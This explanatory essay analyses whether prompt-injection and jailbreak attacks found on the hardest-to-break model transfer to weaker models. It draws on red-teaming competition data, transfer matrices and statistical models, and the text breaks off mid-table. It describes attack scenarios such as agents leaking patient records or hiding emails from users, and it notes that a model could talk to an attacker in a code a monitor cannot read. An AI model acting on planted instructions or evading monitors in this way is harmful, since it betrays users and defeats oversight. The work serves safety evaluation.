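# Whether attacks on the hardest target make the most general safety test

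## What the claim says and how it can be measured

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system to find out how it fails before someone malicious does. Red-teamers write or compute inputs, called attacks, that are meant to make a model break its developer's rules, for instance by explaining how to make a weapon or by forwarding a user's private files to a stranger. An attack that the user types to get past the model's refusals is usually called a jailbreak. An indirect prompt injection is an attack placed in material that an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) reads while working, such as an email or a web page, so the user may never see it.

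A safeguard is anything that stops a model from doing what its developer forbids. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the most common safeguards are training that makes the model refuse malicious requests and monitoring that catches harmful outputs before the user sees them. The institute's testers found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a range of malicious requests, for every system they had tried. The effort required varied widely. Testers broke one leading system within ten minutes of expert time using a publicly known attack, while another, released six months later, took more than seven hours and a newly invented attack.

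Seven hours of an expert's time is a lot to spend again on every new model, so an attack suite is appealing. This is a fixed collection of attacks that testers can run on many models to compare or check them. Developers' own tests are a poor substitute because each developer tests something different. VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared what four developers had published on prompt injection by mid-2026. Anthropic had used an outside benchmark, an automated attack tool and 129 browser environments of its own. OpenAI had reported a single score from an internal test, Meta had used 97 tasks from a public framework called AgentDojo, and Google had published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models. Nobody could rank the four developers from this information. Public institutes would like such a ranking so that people choosing a model for an agent know what risks they are taking on.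 *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives this reason for comparative testing.

A shared suite is only worth building if attacks found on one model also work on others, which they often do. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) found groups of nearly identical attacks that worked on models from several developers. They suspect a weakness in how models are generally trained to follow instructions. This is a reasonable guess based on which attacks succeeded, but the study did not look inside the models.

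Other attacks need a target with particular abilities. *TreeTeaming* (2026) studied models that take images as well as text. Attacks that its own method produced against OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded at least 97.8% of the time on two weaker models. Two earlier methods also often succeeded against GPT-4o (97.8% and 89.2% of the time), but they worked less than 2% of the time on the weaker models, apparently because those models were not capable enough to follow the attack.

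### Three readings of the claim

The claim comes from two public red-teaming competitions, in 2025 and 2026, whose organisers retried successful attacks on other models. Researchers at the security company Gray Swan AI and UK AISI reported in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) that attacks which beat the more robust models tended to beat the less robust ones too. CAISI described the same pattern in the 2026 results and added "but not the other way around". These results suggest a method for testing safety, in which testers find the best-defended model, concentrate on attacking it, and use whatever breaks it to test every other model.

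The recipe rests on three different statements. One, the transfer reading, is that attacks that beat the hardest target also beat weaker models. The competitions provide direct evidence about it, and testers can easily check it by rerunning the attacks on those models. In its extreme form, the claim is that weaknesses are nested, meaning every attack that defeats a stronger model also defeats every weaker one. Real models don't fully fit this pattern, so in practice transfer is a matter of degree.

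The coverage reading makes the far stronger claim that attacks on the hardest target reveal *all* the weaknesses of weaker models. An attack that works on the strongest model may well work on every weaker one without revealing the weaknesses that only a weaker model has. A developer who tested a weak model only with attacks developed against a strong one would learn that the model breaks and could fix those failures, but other failures, perhaps much easier to exploit, would remain. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) lists as future work the closely related question of when red-teaming one model provides evidence about another and when testers still have to evaluate each model separately.

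Another interpretation, the economy reading, is that a given amount of effort yields the most useful suite when it is spent on the hardest target. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) draws a conclusion of this kind from its replays, recommending larger open-source models as stand-in targets for finding attacks with wider reach. Someone can accept the transfer reading and still reject the economy reading, because work on the hardest target yields few attacks per hour. The reverse is also consistent, because a suite could miss many weaknesses and still be the best that anyone could have built with the same money.

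### Attack success rates

The basic measure is the attack success rate, which is the number of successful attacks divided by the number tried, but studies count tries differently. Dziemian and colleagues divided by all chats, including those that participants never submitted for judging. The 2025 competition's organisers divided by user sessions, each of which can include several messages. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many jailbreak studies count goals, meaning harmful requests, instead of attacks, and that the rules for scoring a goal as a success differ from study to study. Often one success among many tries is enough for the goal to count.

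That choice can swamp everything else. If an attack has a fixed chance *p* of working each time and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each try has a probability *p* of 1% of succeeding, and ninety tries produce at least one success about 60% of the time. The rate rises only because the attacker tries more times. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which one method scored 89% and its rival 31%, but the first had 392 responses per request in which to succeed and the second had one, so the two scores don't show which method works better.

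A person or a program must also decide what counts as a success. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attack methods, one of which translates the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. This translation attack scored 96.0% when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% when another language model judged whether the reply was a specific and convincing answer. Many of the replies counted as successes under the first rule had simply translated the request back into English.

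A judge that errs differently on different models is an even bigger problem here. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each actually fail half the time, but the results from a judge with 80% accuracy on each give failure rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other. An error of that size is enough to make testers pick the wrong system as the hardest target.

### How to read a transfer matrix

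To measure transfer, testers take an attack found against one model, the source, and try it on another, the target. The transfer rate is the share of successful attacks on the source that also succeed on the target. A transfer matrix shows these rates for a group of models, with sources as rows and targets as columns.

Suppose attackers make 5,000 attempts on each of three invented models, and that 50 succeed against model A, 100 against model B and 200 against model C. The attack success rates are 1%, 2% and 4%, so A is the hardest target. The testers then run all 350 successful attacks once more on every model:

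| Source of the attacks | Tried on A | Tried on B | Tried on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (50 attacks) | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| B (100 attacks) | 10% | 65% | 60% |
| C (200 attacks) | 2% | 25% | 70% |

In the top row, 35 of the 50 attacks from A also beat B, and 40 beat C. Attacks from C, in the bottom row, mostly fail against the other targets, and only 4 of the 200 beat A. This asymmetry is a small example of the transfer reading.

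The cells on the diagonal, from top left to bottom right, are below 100% even though every attack has already worked once on its own source model. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so an input that worked once can be refused the next time. The share of successful attacks that succeed again on their own source model is the rerun rate, and Dziemian and colleagues also found real rerun rates well below 100%. Transfer rates can be interpreted only alongside the rerun rate. In the invented matrix, attacks from A succeed on B more often (70%) than they succeed a second time on A (60%), so the 30% that failed on B are weak evidence that B has some defence A lacks, since some of them were probably just unreliable attacks.

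Coverage is the share of a model's known weaknesses that a set of attacks reveals, and the matrix doesn't show it. Suppose testers know of ten weaknesses in C, and the 40 attacks from A that beat C all exploit the same two. The transfer rate would be 80%, but coverage would be only 20%. Coverage is also much harder to measure than the transfer rate. Testers have to decide when two attacks exploit the same weakness, and since nobody has a complete list of any model's weaknesses, they can only compare a suite's results with the weaknesses that other attacks have already found.

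### What makes a target the hardest

The hardest target is the model in a given set against which the smallest share of attack attempts succeeds. Which model that is depends at least as much on the test as on the models themselves.

Which model is the hardest target depends partly on who attacks it. A crowd of amateurs and a small team of specialists may well rank the same models differently. The measure also varies, since some testers don't use success rates. Xander Davies of UK AISI compares models by how long his team needs to break them, which he calls a "pretty rough metric". The task matters even more. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) gives the example of a model that took about five hours to break on requests about biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful requests. Such a model could be the hardest target in a biosecurity test and an easy one in a test about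 fraud.

Agents show the same unevenness. Anthropic reported that its model Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside prompt-injection benchmark but scored between two of the company's other models on coding and computer-use safety tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 resisted injections that arrived directly in the chat but did worse when they came through tools and outside content.

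The results also depend on which safeguards are on. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface with extended thinking enabled, injections had succeeded by the 200th attempt 78.6% of the time without added safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. In a constrained coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts without added safeguards. Standing instructions also make a difference. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the company's own website, where a system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API without that prompt.

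Sometimes it isn't clear which model the testers are attacking. Claude Fable 5 is the safeguarded public version of Mythos 5, and according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems* it refused some prompts in independent tests or passed them to the less capable Opus 4.8. An attack that failed on "Fable 5" may therefore have failed against a filter or a different model. The ranking also goes out of date, and Anthropic has since described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an outside benchmark for indirect injections.

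Capability is a poor guide to how well a model is defended. UK AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from the 2025 competition and found almost no relation (R² was 0.097, so capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness). The institute attributes the differences mostly to how much effort developers invest in defences. Greater capability can even weaken those defences, because a more capable model may be able to converse with an attacker in a code that a weaker monitoring model cannot read. *ContextualJailbreak* recommends searching for attacks on larger models, but the largest open-source model in that study was also much less vulnerable to attacks found on the others. It is therefore unclear from the results whether the benefit comes from attacking a large model or a well-defended one.

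### Fixed and adaptive attacks

All the rates in a transfer matrix come from replays, in which testers run the exact input that worked on the source model, unchanged, on the target. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker adjusts to the model or defence under test. Reusing a strategy falls between the two, since the attacker keeps the idea but writes new inputs for the new target. *TreeTeaming* rightly measures strategy reuse separately from the replay of finished attacks, because a strategy can work on a new model even when every old input fails there.

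Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than fixed ones. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, tested an agent that ran on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the models most resistant to injections. The strongest attack already in the AgentDojo framework succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI staff and British colleagues then developed new attacks for this model using some of the framework's tasks, and tested them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. In a separate trial with five malicious tasks, repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

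A successful replay therefore proves more than a failed one. An old attack that beats a new model shows that the model has that weakness, but a model that resists the attack may be sound or may still break when the attack is reworded. The same caution applies to CAISI's "not the other way around". If 98% of the attacks from invented model C fail on model A, that result covers only those 200 texts. A skilled attacker who spent a week adapting the ideas behind them to A might do much better.

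## Evidence from public red-teaming competitions

Gray Swan ran both competitions on the same website. The company built simulated workplaces for AI agents, hid which model was behind each agent, and paid members of the public who got the agents to break their rules. After each contest, researchers replayed some of the successful attacks on other models and recorded how often they worked. The two resulting tables, called transfer matrices, are the main evidence that attacks on the hardest targets also work on other models.

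### The 2025 challenge

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes the first competition, the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, which ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios. In one scenario, the agent was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and participants had to make it disclose information about anyone but the current user. In another, the agent sold insulin under a government price cap of $35 a vial, and participants had to make it charge at least $350. Participants could type their attacks into the chat or plant them in data the agent would read. An automated judge scored the submissions, and UK AISI staff reviewed appeals.

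More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, and participants broke every model in every scenario. Gray Swan (2025) ranked the models by successes per chat. The hardest target was Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on, at 1.47%, followed by the same model with reasoning off, at 1.61%. The easiest was Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, at 6.49%. Planted attacks succeeded much more often than typed ones (27.1% against 5.7%). The average across both kinds, 12.7%, is almost twice the rate for the easiest target, so the organisers must have counted attempts differently for that comparison.

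In the replays, attacks that had beaten the more robust models also worked on many others, and the less robust models were vulnerable to attacks from almost any source model. The organisers suggest that transfer can therefore serve as a rough measure of an attack's strength. In a talk, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, lead researcher Andy Zou put transfer at 15 to 50%, depending on the model. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* describes the matrix of replay results as twelve source models by twelve targets, so it leaves out at least ten of the 22 models in the competition.

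Models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet or OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, tended to share weaknesses. These shared weaknesses do not always follow the overall ranking. One attack template worked in 58% of the scenarios tested on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 45% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. It worked in only 33% on Llama 3.3 70B, although no model in the competition had a worse overall result than Llama. If attacks that work on more robust models always worked on less robust ones too, this template should have done at least as well against Llama as against the Gemini models.

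Attacks that succeeded against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 transferred unusually widely to other models. The claim predicts this for Claude, but the result for o3 is odd because it was only the sixth-hardest target, with an attack success rate of 2.50%. This may be because the organisers added o3 near the end, when participants had spent weeks learning which attacks worked on many models and would naturally have tried those first. Participants made only 13,958 attempts on o3, compared with 92,000 or more on each of the five harder models. The organisers warn that the late start may have inflated o3's attack success rate. It could just as easily have inflated the transfer rates of the attacks that beat o3, since many of them had probably already worked on other models.

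The prizes encouraged participants to reuse attacks across models. Under the rules in Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming*, half the money went to the participants with the most successes, and a success counted only once per participant, model and scenario. Participants could therefore raise their count by using a successful attack on another model, but not by repeating it on the same model in the same scenario. Five people tied for first place with 924 successes each, out of 968 combinations of model and scenario. Many of the attacks listed under a robust model had therefore probably worked on other models during the contest, before any researcher replayed them.

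### The 2026 arena

The second competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, allowed only planted attacks. Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026 that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models over three weeks and succeeded 8,648 times. In 18 of the 41 scenarios, the agent called software tools such as an email or shopping service. In 15 it worked on code, and in eight it operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard. The success rates cover only 37 scenarios because the organisers left out four that they had used for a pilot.

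Each scenario started partway through a conversation between a user and an agent. Participants could read the whole conversation and knew which harmful action they had to cause. They wrote text to fill a single gap in an email, file or web page, and the agent then took one turn. Real attackers rarely know this much, so the organisers treat the participants' success rates as an upper bound for one-turn attacks.

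In nearly all scenarios, an attack also had to stay hidden from the user. For example, an attack on an agent sorting a user's email had to make the agent mark a message about a critical deadline as read and then leave it out of its summary. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model checked whether the agent's final reply revealed the attack.

Claude Opus 4.5 was the hardest target, with an attack success rate of 0.5% across 12,000 attempts. The rates for the smaller Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, were 1.0% and 1.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the easiest target, at 8.5% across 19,600 attempts. The easiest target's rate was about 17 times the hardest's, compared with less than five times in 2025. This wider range left much more room for differences in transfer to appear.

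Part of this gap comes from the rule about concealment. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the conditions for concealment in about half of those cases. The most robust models took the harmful action in only 1–3% of attempts, and when Opus did, it met the conditions 24% of the time. An attack scored as a failure on Opus may therefore still have made the agent take the harmful action and then tell the user, which is better than hiding it but isn't the same as resisting the attack.

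### What the replays showed

For the transfer matrix, the researchers took 2,679 successful attacks, at most nine for each combination of model and scenario, and ran each once on every model. They added two targets that had not been in the competition, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of the Chinese model Kimi K2 with its thinking mode off. Four text-only models skipped the computer-use attacks. These are the main results for six of the source models:

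| Source of the attacks | Number of attacks | Success on Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% (rerun) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | over 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 109, 163 and 182 | 1–5% | over 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5; 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

In the first row, attacks from Opus worked at least 44% of the time on every target, while in the last row, almost none of the 276 attacks from Qwen, an open-weight model made by Alibaba, worked on Opus. The rows in between follow the same trend. Dziemian and colleagues found that nearly every target, including the robust ones, was more vulnerable to attacks from robust sources than to attacks from weak ones.

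Almost all the attacks that participants had found on other models failed against Opus. About 67 attacks, or 2.5% of the collection, succeeded against it. At least 22 of these were first found on Opus itself, since its own attacks worked again at least 50% of the time when rerun. At least another 15 came from Sonnet. That leaves at most 30 successes among the 2,485 attacks from the remaining eleven models, or about 1.2%. CAISI's "not the other way around" is therefore close to literally true for most sources. It's less accurate for Sonnet, which has the same developer as Opus and was the second-hardest target, so the effects of model family and robustness can't be separated using this matrix.

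Attacks on Opus, the hardest target, are most useful for testing models that are themselves fairly well defended. Gemini 3 Pro fell to only 16% of the whole collection but to at least 44% of the attacks on Opus, which makes those attacks nearly three times as effective as an average attack. Qwen fell to 53% of the collection, and the attacks on Opus can't have beaten it more than 81% of the time, so they were at most about one and a half times as effective. A tester who only wants to show that a very weak model can be broken can use attacks from almost any source.

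The attacks from Opus also worked on Gemini 3 Pro, even though that model wasn't in the competition and so nobody could have adjusted an attack to it there.

### Scenarios that the hardest target withstood

Transfer rates are little help in judging coverage, but the number of scenarios in which participants broke each model gives some idea of it. They broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. DeepSeek V3.1 couldn't take part in the computer-use scenarios, but they broke it in all 29 others.

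A suite containing only the successful attacks on Opus would have no attacks for 24 of the 37 scenarios, although participants broke Gemini in all 37. A developer who tested Gemini with this suite would learn that it is vulnerable to prompt injection, but would see examples from only about a third of the scenarios in which it failed. This is the clearest evidence from either competition against the coverage reading.

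There are two reasons not to take the 24 missing scenarios too literally. First, successes on every model kept accumulating at a roughly steady rate, so more attempts would probably have broken Opus in more scenarios. In 2025, when most models faced more than 70,000 attempts each, attackers broke every model in every scenario. Second, an attacker can often adapt an attack to a new situation with little work. The largest group of near-identical attacks in the 2026 collection consisted of 63 texts that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A template found on Opus in one scenario might work on Gemini in several others with one sentence changed. The replays didn't test this, because the researchers ran every attack exactly as submitted.

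Gemini 2.5 Pro also had a weakness that largely didn't show up in the replays. Attacks on it succeeded 16.2% of the time in computer use, nearly double the 8.9% in tool use. Most models were weakest in tool use. Dziemian and colleagues name Opus as the only exception (1.1% in computer use against 0.6% in tool use), but by their own figures Gemini is one too. Only 230 of the 2,679 replayed attacks, or 9%, came from computer-use scenarios. In the replays, 45% of attacks succeeded against Gemini, and it was no longer the weakest model, since Qwen and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier both did worse. The mix of scenarios probably explains some of that change. Gemini looked like one weak model among several when tested with a general collection of attacks that others had found, but people who attacked it directly found that it was far more vulnerable than the rest in computer use.

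Gray Swan published 95 attacks that succeeded on Qwen but failed on every closed model, choosing them because they were safe to release. They make up about a third of the Qwen attacks in the collection. Each was tried only once per target, so a few might work against closed models if retried, but most presumably exploit flaws already fixed in the better-defended models. That fits the idea of nested weaknesses. It is also why attacking only the strong model is not enough, since that would miss the weak model's extra flaws.

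Dziemian and colleagues also sorted the attacks into 27 strategies and compared which worked best on different groups of models. One strategy ranked near the top for OpenAI's models, Claude and the open-weight models, and another was especially effective on OpenAI's models and Claude. The open-weight models were also susceptible to strategies that did not rank highly overall. The researchers take this as a hint that model families may have their own weak points. The evidence is only suggestive because some participants used one strategy repeatedly, and a strategy's success rate partly reflects the skill of the people who favoured it.

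### Do attacks on strong models exploit more basic flaws?

Dziemian and colleagues explain the asymmetry by the kind of flaw each attack exploits. Safety training removes the easy ways to mislead a model, so whatever still works on a well-trained model must exploit something more basic about how language models follow instructions. Other models follow instructions in much the same way, so they have the same flaw. Attacks on weak models often rely on simpler tricks, which stronger models have learned to resist.

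This is plausible, and the groups of near-identical attacks support it somewhat, because a text that works on nine models from several developers can hardly depend on a quirk of one of them. But the same pattern of successes could arise if some attacks are simply stronger than others. The researchers' analysis of strategies is also inconclusive. The strategy with the highest success rate during the competition did slightly worse than three others in the replays (27% against around 30%), and most of the replayed attacks came from weak models.

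*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), Gray Swan's announcement of the results, went further and said that an attacker who cracks the most robust model will "likely crack everything". The matrix doesn't quite show that, because it gives a separate rate for each target. If half of the attacks from Opus work on one model and half work on another, the two halves could be different attacks, and then no single attack would beat both models. Dziemian's conclusion is reasonable for an attacker with several attacks on Opus, because only one of them has to work on each new model, at least in the scenarios where such attacks exist.

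### How far to trust the numbers

The most important row of the matrix is based on 44 attacks. If they were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 30% to 59% for the lowest transfer rate (44%) and about 67% to 90% for the highest (81%). The real uncertainty is greater because the attacks come from at most 17 scenarios (the 13 in which participants broke Opus, plus possibly the four from the pilot), and some may be variations on a single idea. The direction of the asymmetry is still clear, since the gap between 44% and practically zero is much wider than this uncertainty. But 44 related attacks are too few to reliably distinguish a model on which 50% of the attacks from Opus work from one on which 65% do.

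Running each attack only once per target also adds noise. The rerun rates for the Claude and GPT models were at least 50%, about the same as for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Nova 1 Premier and Qwen. Some attacks therefore probably failed on other targets by chance. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend running each attack several times in future.

The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of both the attempts and the successes. Of the five groups of near-identical attacks, the four that covered the most scenarios, including the group of 63, were each written entirely by one person. The matrix therefore partly shows how well the favourite techniques of a few dozen skilled people worked on different models. Participants with other habits might have found attacks on Opus that transferred less well, or better.

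Participants also moved their attacks between models, as they had in 2025. They could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next, which the researchers say may have inflated transfer. Successes on Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply around the time participants discovered templates that worked widely. An attack with Opus as its "source model" succeeded against Opus, but its author may have developed it on an easier model and tried Opus, the hardest, last. Its success on the easier model would then be unsurprising. This matters a great deal for the idea that testers can save effort by attacking the hardest target from the start. Neither competition compared a group that did so with a group that started elsewhere.

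Uneven attention from attackers is less of a worry. The website gave the models random names for each participant and listed them alphabetically by those names, so the default model was effectively random. Most models attracted between 130 and 160 different attackers, and the number of attackers had no clear relation to the success rate. The models' ranking also stayed largely the same as attempts accumulated. The ranking, with Opus as the hardest target, is therefore probably sound for these scenarios and these attackers.

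The ranking is of bare models, however, because the organisers asked developers to switch off the filters that normally screen an agent's inputs and outputs. They also turned thinking off for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Thinking can affect the results, since in the replays 30% of attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 with thinking on and 35% with it off. In everyday use, with filters and thinking on, the hardest target might be a different model, and attacks that beat it might exploit gaps in a filter that no other developer uses. Such attacks may not transfer as well as those in the matrix.

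### Later rounds

Gray Swan planned to repeat the competition every quarter, with new scenarios and the latest models. Anthropic described two of the later efforts when it released Claude Sonnet 5.

One public red-teaming competition had 28 scenarios, and its organisers selected 1,130 of the attacks for a new benchmark dated to the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic adopted the new benchmark because recent Claude models had scored nearly perfectly on the 2025 version. Sonnet 5 did better on the new benchmark than every model from other developers, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, neither of which had been a target in the competition. But the organisers chose the 1,130 attacks because they transferred well, so the collection can't be used to test whether attacks on strong models transfer better than attacks on weak ones.

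The other competition was a one-week bug bounty in which expert red-teamers attacked unnamed models in 11 new scenarios. Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 tied as the hardest targets, with 0.19% of attempts succeeding on each. The rate was 1.41% for the older Sonnet 4.6, 3.08% for GPT-5.5, 6.66% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 14.29% for the weakest model. Anthropic ran its models with high thinking effort and without extra safeguards, while the other developers' models ran as customers would use them, possibly with filters.

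As in the first arena, every one of these models was vulnerable to some attacks, and Claude models were the hardest to break. These success rates can't confirm the asymmetry in transfer because they don't show how attacks on one model performed against another. The best evidence for the asymmetry is still the matrix from the first arena, but developers have since replaced that arena's hardest target with newer models.

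The bug bounty shows that two equally hard targets can be vulnerable in different kinds of scenario. In the tool-use scenarios, no attempts succeeded on Opus 4.8, while 0.35% succeeded on Sonnet 5. In the coding scenarios, 0.41% succeeded on Opus 4.8 and 0.1% on Sonnet 5. At rates this low, a handful of successes could account for the difference. Still, testers who had chosen Opus 4.8 as their one hard target would have ended the week with no successful tool-use attacks to try on other models.

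## What unequal transfer rates prove

In the 2026 replays, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 transferred far better than attacks on weaker models. Part of this asymmetry is arithmetic and would appear even between two models with unrelated weaknesses, so not all of it is evidence that the attacks on Opus exploit a flaw that all the models share.

### Two transfer rates from one pool of attacks

Suppose testers try every attack in a single pool on both a strong model and a weak one. Let S mean that an attack succeeds on the strong model, and W that it succeeds on the weak model. P(W) is then the share of the whole pool that beats the weak model. P(W|S) is the share that beats the weak model among only those attacks that beat the strong one, so it is the transfer rate from strong to weak. P(S|W) is the transfer rate in the other direction. By the definition of conditional probability,

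P(W|S) = P(S and W) / P(S)

P(S|W) = P(S and W) / P(W).

An attack that beats both models counts as a transfer in both directions, so the numerators are the same. As long as at least one attack beats both models, dividing one equation by the other gives

P(W|S) / P(S|W) = P(W) / P(S).

The ratio of the two transfer rates therefore depends only on how often each model fails. If the weak model fails ten times as often as the strong one, the transfer rate from strong to weak is ten times the rate from weak to strong, regardless of which weaknesses the attacks exploit.

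Suppose the pool has 1,000 attacks, of which 400 beat the weak model and 20 beat the strong one. The transfer rates then depend on how many attacks beat both:

| Relation between the weaknesses | Attacks that beat both | Strong to weak | Weak to strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested | 20 | 100% | 5% |
| Independent | 8 | 40% | 2% |
| Mostly separate | 2 | 10% | 0.5% |

If weaknesses are nested, all 20 attacks that beat the strong model also beat the weak one. If successes are independent, an attack that beats the strong model has the same 40% chance against the weak one as any other attack, and 40% of 20 is 8. The last row shows two models that mostly fail to different attacks. The ratio is 20 to 1 in every row, so we can't use the asymmetry to distinguish these cases.

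Comparing P(W|S) with P(W) shows whether success on one model is related to success on the other. Attacks in general beat the weak model 40% of the time. If attacks that beat the strong model beat the weak one 100% of the time, the two are clearly related, but if they beat it 40% of the time, there is no sign of a relation. Transfer from weak to strong adds no information, because P(S|W) exceeds P(S) by the same factor (in the first case, 5% is 2.5 times 2%, just as 100% is 2.5 times 40%).

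This rise is hard to detect in very weak models. If 80% of the attacks in the pool succeed against a model, even perfect transfer can only raise the rate from 80% to 100%.

A rise also doesn't prove that the models share a particular flaw. Suppose half of the 1,000 attacks are too badly written to work on any model. The other 500 beat the weak model 80% of the time and the strong model 4% of the time, and success on one model is independent of success on the other. The totals are still 400 and 20, but 16 attacks beat both. The transfer rate from strong to weak is 80%, twice the weak model's average, because every attack that beat the strong model came from the better-written half. Easy scenarios can have the same effect, since attacks in them tend to work on many models. A fair test would compare attacks of similar quality in the same scenarios.

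### Nested weaknesses and coverage

If weaknesses are nested, the transfer reading is right, and all 20 attacks that beat the strong model also beat the weak one. But those 20 are 5% of the 400 attacks that beat the weak model, so a developer who used them as a test suite would miss the other 380.

This 5% equals the transfer rate from weak to strong, P(S|W), which is the share of the weak model's successful attacks that also beat the strong model. If each attack counts as a separate weakness, that share is also the suite's coverage. So if few attacks transfer from weak to strong, a suite of attacks on the strong model leaves out most of the attacks that beat the weak one.

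Counting every attack separately may be too strict, since many of the 400 could exploit the same flaw. Suppose they fall into ten types of 40 attacks each. If the strong model's safeguards block 95% of each type, the 20 attacks that get through include two of each type. If the safeguards instead block nine types completely and half of the tenth, all 20 belong to one type. The success and transfer rates are the same in both cases, so a transfer matrix can't distinguish them.

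A few attacks can therefore represent every type only if the strong model is still slightly vulnerable to each type. If safety training removes the simpler tricks, as Dziemian and colleagues suggest, some types no longer work on the strong model at all. The explanation for why attacks on the strong model transfer well would then also imply that they leave some types untested.

The answer also depends on how finely testers divide attacks into types. If the 20 attacks were a random sample of the 400, they would include about nine of the ten types on average. If testers instead divided the same 400 attacks into 100 types of four, the 20 attacks would include about 19 types on average, and at most 20. Coverage would drop from about 90% to about 19% without any change to the attacks.

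Real classifications vary just as much. For the 2026 competition, a language model described the tactics in each submission, and a clustering program sorted more than 150,000 descriptions into nearly 1,000 groups. The researchers then reduced these to 27 strategies, using another language model and their own judgement. Each submission had at most eight descriptions, so the 44 attacks from Opus could include all 27 strategies but no more than 352 of the original groups. For a developer, the most useful rule is probably that two attacks are the same type if one fix stops both, but applying this rule requires building and testing the fix.

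### Putting models and attacks on one scale

Nested weaknesses across many models form what social scientists call a Guttman scale. The idea comes from questionnaires. Someone who would welcome an immigrant into the family would presumably also accept one as a neighbour, so if the questions run from least to most demanding, researchers can tell from the number of yes answers which questions got a yes. If attacks formed a perfect Guttman scale, testers could rank them from weakest to strongest, and any attack that beat a model would also beat every less robust model.

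Real results are less tidy, partly because the same attack can succeed once and fail the next time. The Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, replaces certainty with a probability:

P(attack *j* beats model *i*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*_*j* − *r*_*i*)).

Here *s*_*j* is the strength of the attack and *r*_*i* is the robustness of the model. The attack succeeds half the time when the two are equal, 95% of the time when its strength exceeds the model's robustness by 3, and 5% of the time when it falls short by 3. The Rasch model belongs to item response theory, a set of methods for designing and scoring exams. In an exam, *r* is a pupil's ability and *s* is the difficulty of a question.

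In this model, attacks can transfer well even when the targets share no specific flaw. Suppose half the attacks have strength 0 and half have strength 3, while the weak model has robustness 0 and the strong model has robustness 3. About 73% of all attacks beat the weak model, compared with 91% of those that beat the strong one. The second rate is higher because an attack that beats the strong model is probably a strong attack.

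The Rasch model assumes that every attack separates weak models from strong ones equally sharply. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption by multiplying the gap between an attack's strength and a model's robustness by a number called discrimination, which can differ between test items. When discrimination is very high, an attack almost always succeeds if its strength exceeds the model's robustness and almost always fails if it falls short, as in a Guttman scale.

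When attacks differ in discrimination, the best attack can depend on the model. Suppose two attacks of strength 1, with discriminations of 2 and 0.5, are used on the same two models. The first beats the weak model 88% of the time and the strong one 2% of the time. The second beats them 62% and 27% of the time. The first attack therefore works better against the weak model and the second works better against the strong one, although every attack still ranks the models in the same order.

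### How a single ranking fails

A single scale breaks down when models are robust in different ways. Suppose testers try 100 attacks typed into the chat and 100 planted in documents on two invented models:

| Model | Typed attacks that succeed | Planted attacks that succeed | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 12 of 200 (6%) |
| B | 20 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 24 of 200 (12%) |

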